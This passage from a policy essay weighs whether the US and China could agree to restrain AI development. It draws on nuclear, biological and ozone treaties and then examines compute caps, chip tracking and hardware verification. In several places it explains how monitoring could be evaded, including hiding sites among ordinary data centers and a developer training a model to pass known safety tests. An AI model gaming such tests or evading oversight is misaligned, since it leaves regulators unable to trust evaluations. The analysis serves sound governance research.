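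Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also has two plausible interpretations. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

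Companies that go to such lengths to close the gap can be seen as either racing or following. They may be following because copying a leader is an inexpensive way to stay close but a poor way to get ahead. DeepSeek's reported plan to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia fits either reading, since a follower also needs compute to serve its customers.

An agreement depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. If Chinese companies rely heavily on American models, they would slow down too, at least for a while. If they rely mostly on their own research, they would catch up and might then keep going. Nobody has tested this, because the United States has never slowed down. On balance, the evidence suggests that China is more determined to stay close to the United States and become self-sufficient than to be first. But the Chinese government could change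 its plans quickly if it came to believe American claims about superintelligence.

### Rival clubs

Most governments are not in this race, and for a country with no frontier companies, being left out is a more immediate worry than being overtaken. In July 2026 all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity to use AI as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first.

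The UN's 40-member scientific panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel made no policy recommendations because its leaders thought they would politicize its findings. A body like this could give rivals a shared estimate of the risk. But the panel's mandate lasts three years, and the dialogue has only one more session planned, in New York in May 2027.

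The United States sent working-level officials to Geneva, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Its own initiative, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expected America's dismissal of global AI governance to increase China's influence in international organizations, but thought those organizations might matter less as a result.

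Neither club asks its members to hold back. A group that controls the supply of chips could still help enforce a future agreement by withholding chips from nonmembers. So far the United States has used that power to stay ahead, which gives China little reason to trust it as an enforcer.

Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are politically impossible for the United States and China at present, and that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis. It argues that China cannot accept outsiders examining its models' weights and training, and that the United States has no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. But regulation at home would not remove the trap, because American law can't restrain Chinese companies, while a treaty might. The argument about the United States would hold only if Washington didn't care whether China slowed down, or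 preferred to slow it with export controls.

### Moving first

Several governments have adopted costly AI laws without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Since August 2023, China has required companies to put many generative AI services through a security assessment before offering them to the public. The EU's AI Act took effect a year later. It requires developers of the most capable models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

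Europe has few frontier companies to hold back, so it is not a very demanding test. Even so, fear of falling behind has influenced its rules. Chatham House reports that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models before it passed. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months, but this delay does not apply to the rules for frontier models. Europe moved first, but Chatham House finds that few other countries have copied its approach so far.

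California is a better test because most of the leading American companies are based there. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois goes further, requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). All three states acted without waiting for China, or even Congress, and the companies did not leave.

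These laws disprove the claim that nobody can move first, but not the more careful claim that nobody can slow down much alone, because a company can publish a framework and report incidents while training its next model as fast as before. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold at which its law begins to apply. In the fish farm example, such rules would be closer to a filter that cost less than a dollar a month than to the $300 one. China's reviews can delay a product, but they largely concern political content and don't stop a company from training a more powerful model.

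The American federal government has not required even a modest delay before AI models are released. Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary process that lets the government see a frontier model up to 30 days before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. He has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. No government has passed a law imposing the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposed. Such a law would be a much harder test than SB 53, because companies would lose time to foreign rivals.

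Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles on AI should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September. On November 30, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

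A government that felt trapped would wait like this, but so would one that didn't want to upset investors. Chatham House had noted that Britain promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. California's example suggests that Britain could require disclosure and independent checks at home without waiting for other countries. But it needs them to join a promise to keep humans in control, because a system that escaped control elsewhere could still harm Britain. The United States and China are members of the G20, so Burnham can put the proposal to both. Eleven days before Burnham announced it, Trump said he wouldn't allow strong regulation.

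## Whether rivals restrained earlier technologies

Rivals have tried to restrain dangerous technologies many times. The agreements that held were mostly those where cheating brought little advantage or was easy to notice.

| Attempt | What a cheat could gain | What others could see | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A nuclear monopoly, or an end to the American one | Very little inside the Soviet Union | No agreement, then an arms race |
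| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Little, since underground tests stayed legal | Most tests in the air, under water or in space | The three original members kept it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A first nuclear weapon | Declared nuclear material, but not every secret site | Nine nuclear states today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A weapon of doubtful value to a nuclear power | Almost nothing | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
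| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Scientific priority | Published experiments | Scientists kept a short pause, then adopted safety rules |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The cost of switching to substitutes | Trade, and the total amount in the air | An almost complete phase-out |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed a United Nations authority that would control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a plan that put disarmament first. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months,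 the veto would remain, and each government would punish its own violators.

The order of the steps mattered because either side could walk away halfway through. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that after the survey the United States would have had both the Soviet secrets and its own bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, who had to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before it knew what the Soviet Union was building. Two rivals can be unable to agree on a first step even when both prefer the final outcome to an arms race.

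Inspection raised a similar problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have alarmed Stalin, who opposed letting foreign missions into the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied both governments.

But it is doubtful that the two governments were in a multipolar trap. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, thought it gave them diplomatic leverage, and didn't worry much about an arms race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, described the industrial gap with the Soviet Union as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Stalin seemed to fear neither the bomb nor a race, and he was already committed to building his own. If both leaders preferred racing to any restraint they could realistically get, better inspections wouldn't have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe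 call its failure "overdetermined". The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, years before most American planners expected it, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that a country is unlikely to accept a proposal as fair if it locks in a rival's technological lead. The same objection could be made to Amodei's plan to protect the American lead with chip controls.

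### Test bans and non-proliferation

Later nuclear agreements required much less. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, although no treaty required it. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. The pause shows that rivals can keep an informal promise for a while, and that the side planning to break it gets a head start.

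The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, assured senators that even a carefully planned series of Soviet tests could not produce "a significant or permanent lead", as Time's *Defense* reported. The United States was considering more aircraft to collect radioactive debris and more instruments to detect pressure waves and radio disturbances. McNamara conceded that the treaty carried risks and said the most serious was "euphoria", which might make Americans lax.

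All three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere for good, but they kept testing underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. An AI agreement that regulated the public release of models but not their internal use could fail in the same way.

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. According to one study in Hatz's review, this became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The two strongest rivals supported the treaty because it mainly restrained everyone else. It has worked better than many people expected. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North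 Korea left, and Iraq hid a weapons program from inspectors until 1991. Some countries gave up their programs because an ally promised to protect them, so the treaty may not be the only reason the number is so low.

A treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty could help the United States and China keep dangerous AI from other countries and terrorists, but it wouldn't end the race between them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent but goes much further, barring every member, including the most advanced, from developing superintelligence. The nuclear powers never accepted such a ban for themselves, only a vague duty to negotiate disarmament.

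### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little. Britain had proposed a ban that July. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's prohibition on research and its system of on-site verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

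The Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its program at that time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an officially civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the size of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Chas (2022) describes the scale and depth of what Pasechnik and a later defector revealed.

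Mistrust may have contributed to the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the Americans had stopped. Nixon had given up the weapons but had no way to prove it to people who assumed he was lying.

The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty for about two decades without overturning the balance of power, because the weapons added little to what a nuclear power could already do. That limited the harm from relying on a treaty nobody could verify. The harm would be far greater if a hidden AI project could give a country a decisive military advantage.

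### Asilomar

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg's group feared that an altered bacterium might spread a toxin, resistance to antibiotics or cancer. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding.

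Scientists appear to have kept the pause, even though one who broke it might have made an important discovery first. But to get credit, that scientist would have had to publish the experiment, which would have revealed the breach. Colleagues would have disapproved, and a funder could have cut off the money. The pause was also short, with a conference already planned, and the companies that would profit from the technique barely existed. An AI company has more to gain from breaking a pause and can profit from a better model without publishing its methods.

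Soviet scientists took part in Asilomar while their government was trying to use genetic engineering to make better biological weapons. Professional norms can restrain researchers who want their peers' respect, but they did not restrain this military program, whose researchers worked in secret.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. A country that kept using them would save the cost of replacing them and bear only part of the harm, as with the fish farms on the lake. But American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did the same, mainly by preventing many skin cancers. For a country in that position, cutting CFCs was the best choice whatever the others did.

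The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required its members to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, and was later tightened to require them to stop using CFCs altogether. Smaller or poorer countries had less reason to join, so the treaty barred members from trading CFCs with nonmembers. Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. From 1990, richer members also paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty, and the use of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99 percent.

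Substitutes made it much easier to restrict CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements, and consumers could keep using refrigerators. AI has no equally good substitute. Specialized systems might provide some of the benefits, such as new drugs, with less danger, but a government that wanted the military or economic power of a superintelligence would not regard them as a replacement.

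Some producers also broke the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Global atmospheric measurements showed total emissions but couldn't identify their source, just as Schelling's farmers could measure only their combined water use. Other researchers then used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of delay, but an AI agreement would need to detect violations faster if a secret project could finish within months. It also couldn't rely on air monitoring, because computers leave no chemical trace in the atmosphere.

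### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States tried to catch up with the Soviet Union in intercontinental ballistic missiles, although it was already ahead or about to be. The Soviet Union tested one of these missiles in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of the missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

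*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, traces the overestimate of Soviet missile strength to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and Soviet bluffing, as well as the real success of the early tests. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". But its first such missile was so unwieldy that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location. Estimates of Soviet strength in 1961 fell sharply as better evidence arrived.

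| Source of the estimate | Soviet long-range missiles or launchers in 1961 |
| --- | --- |
| US Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |

The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large missile program, had the highest estimate. Satellites settled the question. The first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Still, showing that there were no other missiles was harder than finding a few, because it required pictures of every place where the Soviets might have put them. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) based its low figure on good coverage of just over half of the most likely areas.

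After the Soviet successes of 1957, the mistaken belief led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen programs for attacking the Soviet Union. Correcting the belief didn't stop the buildup. McNamara recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within about a month of taking office in January 1961, he had learned that the gap favored the United States. Yet by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers.

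McNamara's own explanation in 1967 was that a defense secretary has to prepare for a "worst plausible case" (McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*). The Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961, but it could have built many more, and he couldn't be sure that it wouldn't. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said McNamara chose 1,000 because it was "a number that Congress would find acceptably large", not because he could show that the country needed that many (quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2011)).

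The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the idea that overestimating a rival automatically leads to a buildup. He argued that a government responds only if the effort seems worth what it has to give up, and pointed out that McNamara had cited growing Soviet forces as a reason not to build a large missile defense. The missile gap is therefore good evidence that a false belief can speed up a race, but weaker evidence that the truth would have prevented one. The Soviet Union began a massive expansion of its own in the mid-1960s. Although the original gap had not existed, the race was real by 1968, when the Soviet Union had 858 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

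Anyone who claims that China has a secret project to build superintelligence could be overestimating a rival, as the Air Force did with Soviet missiles in 1960, and may have a similar financial interest in doing so. The opposite mistake is also possible, since American officials had earlier underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb.

Satellites later helped the superpowers reach an agreement. In 1972 they froze the number of their missile launchers, strictly limited missile defenses, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. This is probably the closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China, because both sides limited weapons they were building and wanted. But the freeze didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't see inside a missile, so both countries put more of them on each missile. A limit on AI chips could similarly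 encourage companies to get more out of each chip.

### Hardin and Ostrom

Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless someone divides it up or coerces them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom tested this view against studies of real pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Some of these commons had survived for centuries under rules their users had made.

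In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each citizen to graze only as many cows on the shared mountain pasture as he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it could fine offenders and keep half the money. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They hardly needed inspectors, because a fisher who arrived at a good spot on his assigned day would notice anyone who had taken it.

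Ostrom also studied failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum, elsewhere in Turkey, where new and larger boats kept arriving and the fishers never agreed on effective limits. She identified eight features of the commons that lasted, including clear boundaries on who could use the resource, monitoring by the users or people answerable to them, and penalties that started small and increased for repeat offenders. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the tragedy of the "unmanaged" commons.

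Her findings refute the claim that users can never govern themselves, but AI meets her conditions only in part:

- **Known users.** Only a few companies can build frontier AI today, far fewer than the fishers of Alanya. However, cheaper chips and better algorithms could let in newcomers, as happened at Bodrum.
- **Monitoring.** Large data centers are visible, but what runs inside them is not. Rival companies also don't come across each other's secret training runs in the ordinary course of their work.
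- **Graduated sanctions.** A small fine for a first offense suits a farmer who sends one cow too many. It would also suit a company that files a report late. It would be useless against a first offense that led to a catastrophe.

The villagers also had generations to adjust their rules, while AI can change substantially within a year. And they were protecting their own livelihoods, whereas much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who had no part in making the rules.

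### Technologies left undeveloped

Sometimes people give up a valuable technology without any agreement between rivals. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three cases. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Many countries have blocked nuclear power plants or made them far more expensive, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made COVID vaccines available more than a month sooner, but researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

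Social norms were powerful in all three cases, especially when regulators enforced them. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, since the public would blame them for approving something harmful but hardly notice if they blocked something useful. But norms can change quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

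The weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts recognizes, is that it is unclear who could have captured the benefits. A drug company would not have earned most of the value of ending a pandemic a month early. If no company or country stood to gain much by going ahead alone, these were not multipolar traps, however valuable the technology was to the world. AI companies, by contrast, already earn large revenues and expect much more.

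The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected a wider range of examples for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries had started or considered. His full list has about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more study.

The reasons people gave up these technologies matter more than the number of cases. Some projects ended because of rivalries within a government, and others because they seemed too expensive or unlikely to work. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who thought petrol engines were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time explain it at least as well. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years, but they had already defeated their domestic rivals and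 had little need to fear that someone else would use guns against them. Only a few of Maas's cases seem to involve a government that could have gained an advantage but held back because of the danger, a treaty or public pressure.

Maas is cautious about applying these examples to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, earned no money during development and depended on a single institution. None of these conditions holds for AI, which many companies are developing and which makes money at every stage.

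### Choosing the cases

People can find a historical case to support almost any view of AI treaties. The draft treaty on superintelligence cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which few armies badly wanted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a way to pause AI training and lists the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties among its models, but not the Biological Weapons Convention. Skeptics can cite the nuclear arms race. Maas argues that the familiar record is biased in the skeptics' favor, because the weapons that governments built are much better known than the ones they abandoned.

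It is fairer to choose cases by their resemblance to AI before looking at how they turned out. If the important features are a large military advantage, bitter rivals and a project that is easy to hide, the closest matches here are the Baruch Plan, which never came into force, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which failed to stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single shock could have changed the outcome in 1946. They recommend studying how decisions were made instead of relying on the outcome.

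AI may also be harder to restrain than any of these technologies. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. Private companies are building AI for profit, and its dangers are less obvious than those of nuclear weapons were after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. More encouragingly, Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than in 1946 and that the powers knew much more about one another.

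The speed of AI development may matter most. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement lasts only as long as each country would still have time to respond if the other secretly moved ahead. It applies this argument to a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. McNamara could tell senators that even if the Soviet Union openly abandoned the test ban, a single series of tests wouldn't give it a permanent lead. To defend a five-year pause, an American or Chinese official would need to be able to say something similar about a secret AI project, even if its AI could help build a better successor.

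## Whether an agreement could be verified and enforced

Before agreeing to hold back, a government needs to know that it would detect a rival's cheating soon enough to respond. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that without verification, a moratorium could fail even if it were in every country's interest. Most verification proposals start with tracking AI chips.

### Why agreements start with chips

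Developers need algorithms, data and compute to train a model. Anyone can copy algorithms and data in secret, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. These facts come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. They also note that China is building its own supply chain.

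Compute also predicts fairly well what a model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model is among the most capable. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The run would take one chip about 2.9 million days, so finishing in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide in an empty desert, but easier to hide among ordinary data centers, because it is less than a thousandth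 of the capacity of all American data centers. Inspectors would therefore need to find unusual sites and also know what the chips in ordinary data centers were doing.

Better algorithms make the problem harder every year. Scher and his coauthors use Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the example and lists how hard Scher and his coauthors think it would be to find a site of each size.

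| Years of progress | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Finding the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28,900 | 41 MW | Relatively easy |
| 1 | 9,600 | 14 MW | Relatively easy |
| 3 | 1,070 | 1.5 MW | Unclear |
| 6 | 40 | 0.06 MW | Quite difficult |

The current rate may be higher because AI now does some of the research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

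A fixed limit on compute therefore slows AI without stopping it, as Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Scher and his coauthors would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on abilities would also be hard to write. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more precisely regulators define a threshold, the less closely it matches the danger that concerns regulators.

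### A treaty against superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The later MIRI draft works out such a treaty in much more detail and sets four limits.

| Activity | Limit | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
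| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| Training without approval | Banned above 10²² FLOP | 7 days |
| Owning an unregistered group of chips | Banned above the equivalent of 16 H100s | – |

The times are for chips using faster, less precise arithmetic than in the earlier example. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would need to register. The ban on new models would immediately constrain developers, since DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. People could keep using older models, and officials could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

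Countries would have 120 days to move every larger group of chips into registered sites, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center. A training run above the approval threshold but below the ban threshold would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and could use only methods on an approved list.

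The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the compute needed to train it, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Without this ban, the compute limits would soon have little effect. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after four years 16 chips could do in nine days what would take them two years today.

If a country suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council, whose original members are the United States and China, must approve the inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and it could block a formal finding that it had cheated in the same way. The other side could still learn something from a refusal. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND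 working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that countries could presume a party that won't cooperate with verification is breaking the rules.

The penalties start with extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of chips. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment, and the council would review the action afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. Such enforcement might work against a small country, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after a strike on its data centers. Between the United States and China, enforcement would depend mostly on each side's ability to resume AI development or threaten something worse.

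When Scher and his coauthors wrote the draft in 2025, they assumed that running existing models wouldn't do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of that research, a treaty would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require more invasive checks. Given what METR found at Anthropic, a treaty signed now would probably need those checks.

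### Agreements on shared tests

Countries could agree on safety standards without limiting how powerful AI becomes. In an example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test how much each frontier model helped people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk was too high, they would have to reduce it before releasing the model widely.

Members would give up much less under such an agreement than under a moratorium, and would usually gain less by breaking it, perhaps a few weeks' head start on a release. But it wouldn't be much easier to verify. Inspectors would still have to establish which model a company had trained, with what data and code, and whether the model it released was the one they had tested.

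Some of the tests would also have to stay secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass without making it any safer, and questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Baker and his coauthors add that even perfect verification can't show that a rule reduces the intended risk.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares what countries could already verify with what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

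| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Both the MIRI treaty and the shared tests would require countries to regulate what data centers compute. Most of the agreements that countries could already verify would not require anyone to restrain AI development.

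### What inspectors could use

Inspectors have to check that the registered chips are doing what their owners claim, and that nobody is hiding unregistered ones. The Oxford report groups the available methods into four kinds, which Baker and his coauthors divide into six "layers". Ideally, each layer could expose a violation on its own, so a cheater would have to evade all six.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
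| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence gathering, including satellites | Large sites, their power supply and some secret projects | In use, but can't reliably show what chips compute |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Countries could start soon, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a company's or government's account | Countries could start soon, but people may lie successfully |
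| Security features in chips | Which code ran on which data | On some leading chips, but not secure enough against a major power |
| Devices that monitor data passing between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Needs development |
| Sensors that measure power use | Whether the chips did more work than their owner declared | Needs development |

Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. They concede that nobody knows how hard or expensive this would be at scale. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace much of the world's stock. It would also be hard to prove that such a feature had no hidden purpose.

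The most promising methods would let a country prove what it had computed without revealing its models. When its data center ran a computation, the hardware would produce a short code that identified the data without disclosing it. Later, the country would take the data to a neutral data center that both sides had built and guarded. The code would confirm that this was the same data, and the other side would run its tests on it there. Both sides would see the result, but neither would see the other's data or tests.

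Parts of a verification system already exist. In *AI Verification*, Harack (April 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected shared code and ran it on data they kept private from one another. He believes companies and regulators could use the same approach widely today. However, the technology is designed for commercial secrets, and he wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. He expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policy work.

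### What a cheat would gain

Verification works partly by letting each side make its restraint depend on the other's. In the version of Carlsmith's example where a rival-led world is worth nothing, rushing alone is worth 0.50, holding back together 0.45 and rushing together 0.25. If there were a one-in-five chance that the rival would notice cheating at once and rush too, cheating would be worth 0.45, the same as holding back together.

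Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, build a similar model around a proposed "guarantee processor", sealed with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor would prove what the chip had done and could restrict what the chip did next. To prevent either side from hiding a weakness in the device, each could design one of two processors whose outputs had to match.

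In their model, a country that cheats gets a head start, but once its rival finds out, both race without limits. Joint restraint is worth 1, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. An agreement is stable if

*V* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

where *V* is the value of winning safely, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the country that cheated first comes out ahead. Faster detection lowers *q*. If two evenly matched rivals could detect cheating immediately, *q* would be about 50 percent. The table shows how high it can rise before cheating pays.

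| Value of winning, relative to joint restraint | 10% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk | 40% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 74% | 83% | Cheating never pays |
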